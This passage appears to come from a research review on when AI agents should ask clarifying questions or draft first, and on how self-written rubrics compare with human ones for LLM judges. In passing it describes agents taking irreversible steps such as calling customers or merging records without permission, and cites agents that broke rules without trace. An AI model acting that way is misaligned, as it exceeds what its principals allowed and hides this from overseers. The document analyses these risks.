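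*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a prompt, with no training, to separate a model's uncertainty about the request from its confidence in its action. At each step, the model first rates how incomplete the request is. A rating of 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means it leaves out something the user probably has a preference about, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model then chooses an action and rates its confidence in it. If the first rating is 0.5 or higher, the model has to ask the user for clarification. Both ratings, with a short explanation of each, stay in the agent's history for later steps.

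Matsnev tested this with GPT-5.1 and four open-weight models on an online shopping task and a simulated household task, after removing details from half of the requests. A shopping request might lose its colour and material, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". When the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. Matsnev scored the agent by F1, which combines the share of its questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. On the household task, average F1 was 73 per cent higher than with a single confidence score, and 36 per cent higher than with a single score that the agent could look back on.

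These gains are measured from a low baseline. Since half the requests were incomplete, an agent that asked every time would have an F1 of about 0.67. Matsnev's method averaged 0.68 on the household task and 0.455 on the shopping task. Accuracy is a fairer measure because it penalises needless questions more. The method correctly decided whether to ask in about 68 per cent of household tasks but only 49 per cent of shopping tasks, about the same as a coin toss. This is probably because a shopping request that doesn't mention a colour still looks complete, while "put a mug somewhere" is obviously incomplete. The summary request is more like the shopping request, since it also looks complete.

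The extra ratings also seem to make agents less successful. Across all the models and five sets of tasks, average success fell from 28.6 per cent with a single score to 27.8 per cent when the agent could look back on that score, and to 27.0 per cent with both ratings. In runs that only the new method failed, Matsnev found that agents wrote at length about whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to the action.

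GPT-5.1 was overconfident about its actions under every method and on every set of tasks. If models are equally overconfident about what a request means, they will ask too rarely. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of what a request means, when it should be 60 per cent sure, will estimate the value of the person's answer at 0.04 instead of 0.32.

### Training a model to ask

Training can reward good questions directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) first showed that prompting can work badly with a small model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The test used questions about financial tables, about 16 per cent of them ambiguous. When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask for clarification, it did so for about 33 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 41 per cent of the clear ones. When the prompt made it ask every time, its answers scored 0.177 for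 overlap with the correct ones, compared with 0.312 when it never asked.

Their training method, CIGAsk, uses separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask, alongside the usual reward for a correct final answer. The reward for when to ask depends on whether the people who built the dataset had labelled the query ambiguous:

| Query | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
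| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The difference between asking and staying silent is 0.6 on an ambiguous query and 0.3 on a clear one, so the training treats a missed question as twice as bad as a needless one. That ratio is the same for every query, but under the value-of-information rule it would depend on how bad a mistake would be.

The reward for how to ask is called counterfactual information gain. A second copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ twice. The first estimate uses the conversation $h$ including the user's reply $u$, and the second uses the same conversation with the reply removed:

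$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid h) - \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid h \setminus u)$$

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The training multiplies this by 0.3, which gives a reward of 0.33. If the reply adds nothing, the reward is zero, so the model gains nothing by asking vague questions. In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", the user only rephrased the request, and the model gave a wrong figure of 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant and correctly answered 73,260.

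After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers scored 0.795. It asked a clarifying question on about 87 per cent of ambiguous queries and 26 per cent of clear ones. If 16 per cent of queries are ambiguous, about six in ten of its questions go to people whose request was already clear. Another model, Gemma-2-9B, was more selective after the same training. It asked on about 81 per cent of ambiguous queries and only 3 per cent of clear ones, so about one in six of its questions would be needless under the same assumption.

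Li and colleagues also removed each reward in turn. Without the reward for when to ask, the model asked questions about only 17 per cent of ambiguous queries. Without the reward for how to ask, it still asked questions about 76 per cent of them, but its answers after asking were worse, scoring 0.700 instead of 0.768. When the model in training, rather than the unchanging copy, scored the usefulness of its questions, the overall score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

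In all these experiments, a language model with access to the user's intended meaning played the user. Results were similar with GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter model in this role, but much worse with a 3-billion-parameter model. In a check of eight conversations, the smallest simulator's reply matched the user's intention only once. When asked which expense it meant, it said research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. The model trained with this simulator asked for clarification on only 46 per cent of ambiguous queries, because bad answers made asking less worthwhile, much as the formula predicts.

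Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply a similar idea to agents that use tools. They leave the agent unchanged and train a separate, much smaller model to ask the questions. After each tool call, this clarifier looks at the result and decides whether to ask the user a question. Its reward is the change in the log probability it gives to the user's true goal, averaged per word or word fragment. The reward is zero if it asks nothing and negative if the exchange makes the goal look less likely. The simulated user reveals details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could be rewarded for asking almost anything.

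The clarifier was trained on simulated retail customer service and tested on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions per task and 0.3 extra steps in total. An untrained clarifier more than four times the size asked about twice as often and lowered success slightly, to 23.0 per cent. Training the small clarifier to ask questions that an AI judge would score highly for quality also worked poorly. With the weakest Qwen agent, it raised success on retail tasks but cut it on airline tasks from 14.3 to 8.0 per cent. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the results of a few tasks can change these figures a lot.

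Some of these agents had little more to gain from asking, so the gain of 3.7 points is more substantial than it looks. When Deng and colleagues gave that same Qwen agent the user's full intentions at the start, its success rose only from 15.4 to 18 per cent, compared with 17.8 with the trained clarifier. Nearly all of its remaining failures happened because it was bad at the task. The strongest agents gained more from the clarifier, up to 6.4 points, presumably because they could make better use of the answers. In a separate test with different limits on the number of questions, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell, which Deng and colleagues attribute to redundant exchanges distracting the agent.

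Both training methods depend on a written record of what the user wanted. CIGAsk needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every query, and the clarifier needs the user's true goal. Financial tables and airline bookings can supply these, but nobody has a record of the ideal page for tomorrow's board meeting. The simulated users also had a definite intention from the start, even when they reported it badly. A manager who hasn't yet decided what the page should do may need to see a draft before any question will help.

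## The case for starting work and refining the standard later

The manager might say "the main points, I suppose" when asked what a good board summary would contain. But on seeing a page that opens with a chart of late deliveries, the manager might say at once that the chair dislikes charts, that the regions matter more than the total, and that the page should mention the batteries. The manager already knew all this but didn't think of it until they saw the page.

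People often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it, so a rough attempt may get a better standard out of them than a question or a blank rubric would. Some people go further, on weaker evidence, and say that part of good judgment can't be put on a list and that people judge worse when they have to give reasons.

### Criteria that come from grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and a study of nine people using it. All nine had experience building products or company systems on language models. They had to check GPT-3.5 Turbo's work on 100 tweets. The model was supposed to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags.

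Participants had up to 40 minutes. They could ask GPT-4 to suggest criteria, write their own, or grade some outputs first. While GPT-4 turned the criteria into checks, participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their marks.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out many of their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, meaning that a person's criteria change because of the outputs they look at. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any response that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass responses in which most items were proper nouns.

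Two participants understood the rule about hashtags differently. One took it to mean that a tweet containing "#Nike" should not produce an entry for Nike. The other wanted the entry, but without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the hashtag character and suited only the second. Both would presumably have answered yes to a clarifying question such as "Should I exclude hashtags?" The first participant could state the rule more precisely only after grading several outputs.

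Two participants graded before choosing criteria, and both found this useful. One said they couldn't have got all the rules from the prompt alone. Another participant, who had chosen criteria first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. But eight of the nine participants said that GPT-4's suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and they typically deleted a few and added one or two of their own. A list written by a model can therefore partly substitute for a draft, because it gives people something to correct.

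Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't settle their criteria completely before judging outputs, but a study of nine volunteers working for under an hour can't establish that. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about criteria without seeing outputs, so some of the changes may have come from the extra time to think. Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have ended the drift, which they compare to the way courts keep revising standards as new cases arrive, but they didn't test this. The study does show that criteria can drift quickly, even among people who know the technology well.

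The researchers also ran a test without participants, using product descriptions written by a model. Four checks based on criteria the researchers chose caught 73 per cent of the bad descriptions. Nine checks from an automated system, which drew its criteria from the prompt, caught 49 per cent with the same rate of false alarms. On summaries of medical calls, the two approaches did equally well. The researchers had graded all the outputs themselves, which may have informed their criteria and given them an advantage over the automated system.

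Criteria drift is a finding about people. The agent learns something it couldn't have known when the manager reacts to a draft, but rereading its own draft and revising its own rubric doesn't show it what the board will decide.

### Learning from drafts or fitting them

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) looked at drift more directly by collecting criteria before and after people saw outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant read three requests, such as one from a woman with Crohn's disease asking for dietary advice. Participants spent about ten minutes per request writing criteria from the request alone, then about 15 minutes reading three models' responses and adding or revising criteria. In August 2024, five language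 models, including GPT-4, went through the same two stages.

Both groups of people changed their criteria after seeing the responses, as Shankar and colleagues' participants had. The experts wrote different kinds of criteria at each stage. Before seeing any responses, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions and none about whether the response was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote or revised an average of 0.6 about follow-up questions and 4.2 about being easy to understand. The later figures count only new and revised criteria, so the dietitians hadn't necessarily dropped their earlier ones. The change suggests that they could state much of their professional knowledge in advance but noticed problems of presentation only when they had a response to read.

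Some of the later criteria corrected the responses. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a response recommended them. Other criteria seem to have been copied from the responses. After reading a response that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added that a response should say "right away" whether a product is ideal.

The models' later criteria tended to describe what the responses already contained, and the models didn't add criteria for what was missing or wrong. In one exercise on giving hints, a teacher wrote that the response should stop after the first step, while a model wrote that it should break down the next steps. Szymanski and colleagues used short, simple prompts and models that are now old, so current models may do better. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of letting an agent refine its rubric by looking at its own work.

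Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this drift is real and how much is overfitting, which in machine learning means that a model fits its training examples too closely to work on new ones. The same doubt applies to the two participants in the earlier study who relaxed their rule from all proper nouns to most. They may have realised that the rule was too strict or lowered it to a level that GPT-3.5 Turbo could reach, and we can't tell which from the change alone.

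One way to tell whether a new criterion is a general standard or a reaction to one draft is to try it on work that played no part in producing it. If a manager reads a draft and asks for figures by region, the agent can check whether the manager would also want them in a summary with a different layout. A criterion against unsupported claims would easily pass this test, but a preference for a two-line verdict at the top might apply only to the draft that prompted it.

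Showing two very different drafts also helps. If the only draft is about deliveries, the manager will probably suggest ways to make it a better page about deliveries and may never mention the recall.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend developing criteria in stages. Experts write criteria before seeing outputs and, if the budget allows, return afterwards to look for errors and omissions. Lay users contribute when they try the product. Models draft basic criteria from the request, before any outputs exist. This is a sensible way to use what people know in advance while still learning from drafts, but Szymanski and colleagues haven't tried the workflow in practice or tested whether criteria from either stage make scores more reliable.

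### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

The classic evidence that some judgments are hard to put into words is a study of strawberry jam. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences among five jams with experts' ratings. Experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's guide to running the experiment as a teaching demonstration. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

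The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives the results as correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute is close to what a judge does with an analytic rubric.

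Wilson and Schooler offer a different explanation for each exercise. Analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* gives the example of a car buyer who finds it easier to justify a purchase by its fuel economy than by its sporty image, and so may give fuel economy too much weight. Evaluating many attributes shows people that every option has some good points and some bad ones, so their ratings move towards the middle and differ less between options.

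The jam result has weaknesses. The MIT Press Reader points out that students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, perhaps because they expected someone to check for consistency. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have been relying on faded memories. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the matter. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel report much the same pattern as the original, but theirs was a teaching demonstration, which is weaker support than a formal replication.

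The bolder idea that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted has held up poorly. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment with almost 400 participants in which about 60 per cent picked the best option whether they deliberated, decided at once or did something else first. The experiment tested distraction, not writing down reasons, so it doesn't refute Wilson and Schooler, but it does count against the popular advice to think less.

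Expert agreement is also a questionable standard for taste. In a later paper, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a changed attitude isn't necessarily worse, and that attitudes formed after reflection might even be better informed, though they suspect the change can do harm. If the manager prefers a plain page after thinking about it, there is no panel of experts on board summaries to confirm that the first reaction was right.

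The students in the jam study had already tasted the jams when they gave their reasons, so the study doesn't support drafting before writing criteria. If giving reasons distorts judgment, it can do so after a draft as well as before one. An agent that shows the manager a page and asks "What exactly is wrong with it?" may get whatever complaint is easiest to express, such as the font. It may learn more by letting the manager edit the page or choose between two versions, but it would then have to infer the criteria from the edits or the choice, and it could get them wrong.

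### What OpenAI tells developers

OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.5 is sometimes close to a case for getting on with the work. OpenAI tells developers to describe the result they want and let the model choose how to reach it. *Using GPT-5.5* recommends step-by-step instructions only where the exact path matters. For the complaints summary, a developer would ask for a page the board can use to make a decision, with counts that match the files, and let the agent choose how to sort the complaints.

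This leaves only the method open, since the developer still states the success criteria. *Using GPT-5.5* warns that when a task has weak stopping criteria, a higher reasoning setting can lead to overthinking and unnecessary searching. An agent that doesn't know what the page is for won't necessarily do better by thinking longer.

A sample prompt for a "steady task-focused assistant" tells the model to prefer making progress over asking for clarification when the request is clear enough to attempt. The model should ask only narrow questions, and only when missing information carries a real risk or would substantially change the answer. A neighbouring sample, for a more expressive assistant, encourages good questions "when the problem is blurry". These samples are starting points for different products, so neither is a general rule for the model.

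Even the task-focused prompt would allow a question about the board's decision, because the answer would materially change the page. It would rule out questions about the heading or the typeface.

OpenAI says the newer GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions, so it may stop when the user expects it to continue. For developers who don't want this, OpenAI supplies prompts that tell the model to favour action and finish the work it already has permission to do before seeking the user's approval. The prompts make an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible steps.

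OpenAI also describes two features that reduce the need to choose between asking and starting work. The model tends to ask questions that don't block its work, and a user can correct it partway through without losing what it has finished. An agent could ask the manager about the board while it counts the complaints, since it will need the counts whatever the answer is. The question still interrupts the manager, but the agent doesn't have to wait for the answer.

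### Stating an assumption and carrying on

An agent can state a reasonable assumption and do the work, rather than asking first or guessing silently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide suggests using placeholders or clearly labelled assumptions instead of invented details when a draft has little evidence to cite.

The AI should state its guess and explain what a correction would change. For example, it could write, "I assumed the board is voting on the courier's contract. If it is voting on a recall, I would lead with the six battery complaints." A vague note such as "I made some assumptions about the audience" gives the manager nothing to correct. The note should go in the message that accompanies the page, because a note on the page itself might end up in front of the board.

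The earlier value-of-information figures show when this works. The right page is worth 1, the wrong page is worth 0.2, and having the manager answer a question subtracts 0.1. Suppose reading the note subtracts 0.02. If the assumption is wrong, reading the unsuitable draft and replying subtracts another 0.15, more than answering a question, and the agent then writes the right page. If the assumption has a 0.6 chance of being right, the draft and note are worth 1 − 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.92 on average.

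| Situation | Guess silently | Ask first | Draft and state the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confident, manager can answer | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 95% confident, manager can answer | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 60% confident, manager says "I don't know" half the time | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Drafting is barely better than asking when the manager can answer. Its advantage is much larger in the last row, on the assumption that a manager who can't answer the question will still recognise the wrong page. That is plausible if the manager knows about the recall but didn't connect it with the question, and implausible if nobody has told the manager what is on the agenda.

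The figures in the table also depend on the manager always noticing a wrong assumption. If a busy manager notices only half the time, the draft in the first row is worth 0.79, well below the 0.90 from asking. The manager would have to notice about 92 per cent of the time for the draft to match asking. In the last row, where asking is less useful, about 31 per cent would be enough. So a stated assumption is a poor substitute for a question the manager could easily have answered, unless the manager will read the note.

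A draft can reveal assumptions that the agent would leave out of a note because it doesn't know it is making them. If the page leads with deliveries, the manager can see how the agent understood the task, even if the agent never considered an alternative.

One of OpenAI's GPT-6 prompts also tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or disclaimers because of hypothetical risks. A model that follows instructions closely might then leave out a note about the board's decision, even though the note is neither a warning nor a disclaimer. A developer who uses that prompt should probably add that the model is welcome to state its assumptions.

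### When there is no second attempt

This case depends on the manager being able to correct the draft before it matters. If the agent emails the page straight to the board, the board sees the mistake along with the stated assumption, before the manager can correct either. On the earlier figures, sending the page at 60 per cent confidence was worth −3.4. Even if a quick correction halved the damage from a wrong page, from 10 to 5, sending it would be worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, still worse than sending nothing.

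The agent can usually avoid this by writing the page straight away but waiting for the manager's approval before sending it, which keeps most of the benefit of starting early.

Sometimes the work can't be undone. An agent that calls the six customers with overheated batteries to check the details has alerted them to a possible recall, whatever happens to the draft. An agent that merges duplicate customer records to get a cleaner count has changed the company's data. The manager wouldn't learn of either action from the finished page, so the agent needs permission for such steps before it starts work. Huang and colleagues' agents could likewise break rules without leaving a trace in the result.

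A draft can also take too much time and money, or arrive too late to revise. If the agent needs six hours and a paid database to produce the first page, it would save time and money by first asking the manager what the board is deciding, which the manager can answer in four words. And if the page is ready at midnight but the manager first opens it ten minutes before the meeting, the board will get the first draft.

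## Do self-written criteria improve judgments and work?

An agent that writes a rubric from the request alone learns nothing new, so the rubric can only help it use what it already knows more carefully. Researchers have tested this by giving the same AI judge no rubric, its own rubric or a human-written one, and counting how often it picks the better of two responses. The judge's own rubric has usually helped a little or not at all, and in some tests it has made the judge much less accurate.

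### The RubricBench comparison

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,147 hard pairs of responses from existing benchmarks, which already recorded the better response in each pair. Some pairs were hard because the request had several requirements, including ones the user hadn't stated. In others, the worse response looked better because it was at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. In still others, a correct conclusion could hide faulty reasoning.

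Each judge compared pairs of responses under three conditions: with no rubric, with criteria it wrote from the request, and with yes-or-no criteria from human experts, usually four to six per request. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
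| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored well below the 50 expected from guessing, probably because they were swayed by length and polish, and in many of the pairs the longer or more polished response is the worse one. DeepSeek gained 19 points with its own rubric. The other six judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points with theirs, and GPT-4o-mini still did worse than guessing. Switching from the judge's own rubric to the human one added 22 to 28 points, with a median of 27.

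More computation didn't close this gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics for each request instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed around 57 per cent. Rounds of revision did no better. But with two of the human criteria for each request, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 per cent, and with eight, 85.3 per cent.

The criteria seem to be a bigger problem than the judges' ability to apply them. Two human annotators judged 100 of the pairs and got 92 per cent right with the human rubrics, but only 61 per cent with rubrics written by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini got 83 per cent right with the human rubrics and 54 per cent with its own. The annotators didn't judge the pairs with no rubric, so we can't tell whether Gemini's criteria misled them or just failed to help.

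### What the models left out

One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required a response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3 per cent to one that asked for the rate. Another user wanted Java code to translate "all the cases" of one database language into another, which isn't realistic. The human rubric rewarded a response that admitted this and handled a stated subset. The model's rubric required "all cases" and penalised the honest response for not covering them all.

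In both cases the model carried a flaw in the request into its criteria. An agent could do the same with the complaints summary by writing "leads with the largest category", which assumes that the board isn't meeting about the batteries. The problem was worst on safety, where the right response is often a refusal, because a refusal fails any criteria that require everything the user asked for. Judges got 25 to 39 per cent of the safety pairs right with self-generated rubrics and 89 to 95 per cent with human rubrics.

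Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' criteria with the human ones. Five methods of writing rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria, and between 54 and 76 per cent of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. The paper's term for these unmatched criteria, "hallucinations", is too harsh, because the matching rules exclude anything noticeably broader than the human version, and a sensible criterion can be one the experts didn't think of. The method that recovered the most human criteria started from general categories that people had chosen.

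### Did the human criteria have an unfair advantage?

Zhang and colleagues had two expert annotators draft each rubric from the request without seeing either response, and a senior reviewer kept only what they agreed on. These precautions were meant to stop the experts from writing criteria to fit a response they already knew was better, in which case the 27-point gap would have meant very little.

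The reviewers then tested the human rubrics on other model responses, to check that the criteria still separated good responses from bad ones. The models' rubrics had no such check, so the comparison wasn't perfectly even. Three people also worked on the human rubrics, though the tests with extra computation suggest that more effort wouldn't have improved the models' rubrics much.

The human rubrics' mistakes are further evidence that the annotators didn't work backwards from the labels. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a polite email saying that the sender has no partners yet and will follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness, so it favoured a long reply full of topics the user hadn't raised over the short reply that was labelled better. An annotator who had seen the label would be unlikely to write that criterion.

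People can also write good criteria in advance in other fields. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, fixed its rubrics before the scientists had read any AI-written paper. The rubrics later reproduced all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had followed the direction the scientists set, but agreement on scientific quality and impact was only about 69 per cent. Criteria fixed in advance can therefore capture the conditions a result must meet, but they are a much poorer guide to how good it is.

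The experts probably do better mainly because they share the tastes of the people who labelled the responses. That is fair, since a judge is supposed to know what people want, but the gap then partly measures how closely the criteria match one group's standards. Some users would be happy with a savings figure based on a clearly stated 3 per cent, though it would have lost marks under the human rubric.

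The benefit of good criteria held up when Sun and colleagues ran RubricBench again with a very similar prompt, but the small average gain from self-written criteria didn't. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini got 56.1 per cent right, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 40.2. That 15.9-point difference is larger than the effect of the model's own rubric in either study, which added 6.5 points in the first and took away 4.3 in the second. Across the five judges that Sun and colleagues compared, accuracy averaged 57.4 per cent without a rubric and 57.3 with a self-generated one, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 7.9 points and Qwen3.5-397B lost 6.1. Accuracy was again far higher with human rubrics, reaching 83.1 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

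### Consistent with themselves, but not with each other

A model can apply its own rubric consistently and still give scores that differ from those of other models and people. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had models write criteria and score text with them on four datasets, a procedure they call GER-Eval. The models wrote clear criteria suited to the task and applied them consistently, but each model agreed much less with other models than with itself, and less with human judgments too. Scoring was also less reliable on tasks that depend on facts and specialist knowledge. GPT-4o agreed with other models more than open-weight models such as Llama did.

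A judge that gives the same score twice may just be repeating its own habits, so the repeated score is weak evidence that the judgment is right. Asking a second model to write its own rubric is more informative. If one rubric for the complaints summary puts volume first and the other puts safety first, the request probably doesn't make clear which matters more, and the manager should decide.

The human rubrics in RubricBench worked well for all seven judges, so different models can share a rubric. The problem is rubrics that reflect one model's habits. Chen and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they conclude from the GER-Eval results that it is unsound to write a rubric with one model and give it to every other model.

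Self-written rubrics do poorly against expert ones in specialist fields too. *GenRubric* (2026) used 700 questions from healthcare, finance, law and research, each with an expert rubric and responses from eight models. The researchers ranked the responses by the expert rubric and then by one Qwen3.5-397B wrote. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

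### Why longer lists don't fix it

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, offer some mathematics that helps to explain why sampling more rubrics achieves so little. They treat each criterion as a noisy vote for one of the two responses. In the simplest case, the chance that the weighted vote picks the wrong response is at most

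$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion favors the better response, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the criteria's errors vary, individually and together. The limit on the error falls as the fraction grows.

Suppose there are $m$ criteria with equal weights, each leaning the right way by the same amount $\mu$, with errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two. The fraction becomes

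$$\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Using 20 criteria instead of one makes the fraction 20 times as large if their errors are independent, but only 1.9 times as large if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more criteria can never make it more than twice as large. A model that writes "is clear", "is easy to follow" and "is well organised" has mostly written the same criterion three times.

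The formula also assumes that every criterion favors the better response at least slightly. "Gives a numerical answer" favors the worse response when the user has left out the interest rate, and adding more criteria like it would make the judge more confident in the wrong choice.

### Writing criteria after seeing sample answers

Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B as judges on two benchmarks. JudgeBench has pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The researchers used the 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both answers. Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE, has about 10,200 pairs from a public site where people vote for the better answer. In each test, the judge wrote its own criteria. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

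| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Repaired | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Both judges scored at least 10 points lower on both benchmarks when they used criteria written from the request alone. On JudgeBench they did worse than guessing, so either the criteria tended to favour the wrong answer or many pairs tied and the ties counted as errors. Generic criteria would produce many ties. Part of the drop may come from the scoring method, which checked each answer separately against each criterion.

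In the third row, the model received eight sample answers to the same question before writing its criteria, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These criteria were much better than those it wrote without samples, but they beat using no criteria in only one of the four results.

The repaired rubrics in the last row came from a method called recursive rubric decomposition. It starts with an average of about seven criteria based on eight sample answers. Whenever more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. The method then drops criteria that overlap, along with any that favour an answer from the small Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o. It stops after rejecting 15 proposals, which usually leaves about 20 criteria. Finally, it weights the criteria so that those measuring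 the same thing aren't counted several times.

The repaired rubrics beat using no rubric in all four tests, by between 4 and 17.7 points. But much of the largest gain depended on another model's answers. When GPT-4o saw only its own sample answers, the repaired rubrics scored 62.3 on JudgeBench instead of 73.3. With only Gemini 2.5 Pro's samples, they scored 72.4. Gemini is the stronger model, and GPT-4o may have got the right answer to some mathematics or coding questions from its samples. That would improve the judging without GPT-4o working out for itself what a good answer needs.

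The method may not work as well elsewhere. Sun and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B, where it got 57.6 per cent right, compared with 59.0 per cent for the judge's ordinary self-generated rubrics. They were promoting a rival method and had no original code to run, so their version may have fallen short of the original. Building rubrics for 1,147 requests also took more than 273,000 separate checks of sample answers.

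### Learning criteria from people's choices

The rival method, Sun and colleagues' support vector rubrics, did almost as well as human rubrics on RubricBench. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.1 per cent for human rubrics, which cut the gap from 24.1 points to 0.3.

Sun and colleagues start from the premise that models tend to describe a good response when they need to say what separates two close ones. Their method therefore uses pairs in which people have already chosen a winner. A model reads both responses and proposes criteria that the winner meets better than the loser. They did this with 36,591 examples from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences, and merged the results into a bank of about 1,000 criteria.

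A small neural network then learns which criteria are relevant to which kinds of request, and the method learns a general weight for each one. Its verdict on responses $r_a$ and $r_b$ to a request $x$ comes from the sign of

$$F(x, r_a, r_b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, r_a, r_b)$$

The relevance of criterion $i$ to the request is $\alpha_i(x)$, its general weight is $w_i$, and $z_i$ runs from 1.25 if the criterion fully favours $r_a$ to −1.25 if it fully favours $r_b$. For the short-email request, suppose "sticks to what the user asked for" has a relevance times weight of 0.6 and "covers every point" has 0.3. If the first criterion fully favours the short reply ($r_a$) and the second fully favours the long one ($r_b$), the total is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375, and the short reply wins. If the two products of relevance and weight were equal, the criteria would cancel out.

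After each round of learning, the method finds pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. For each of these pairs, a model writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the winner, and the method derives more criteria from these harder comparisons. The name comes from support vector machines, which separate two categories using the cases closest to the boundary between them. The bank of criteria is fixed after three rounds. For a new request, the method picks six criteria before the judge sees either response.

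These rubrics are only partly self-written. A model wrote the criteria, but people's choices determined which ones were kept and how much each counted. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8 to 64.3, only about 5 points higher than with the judge's ordinary rubrics. Models seem able to write useful criteria but much worse at weighting them. The method seems closer to what Shankar and colleagues' participants did when they worked out their criteria by grading outputs, except that it uses thousands of other people's grades.

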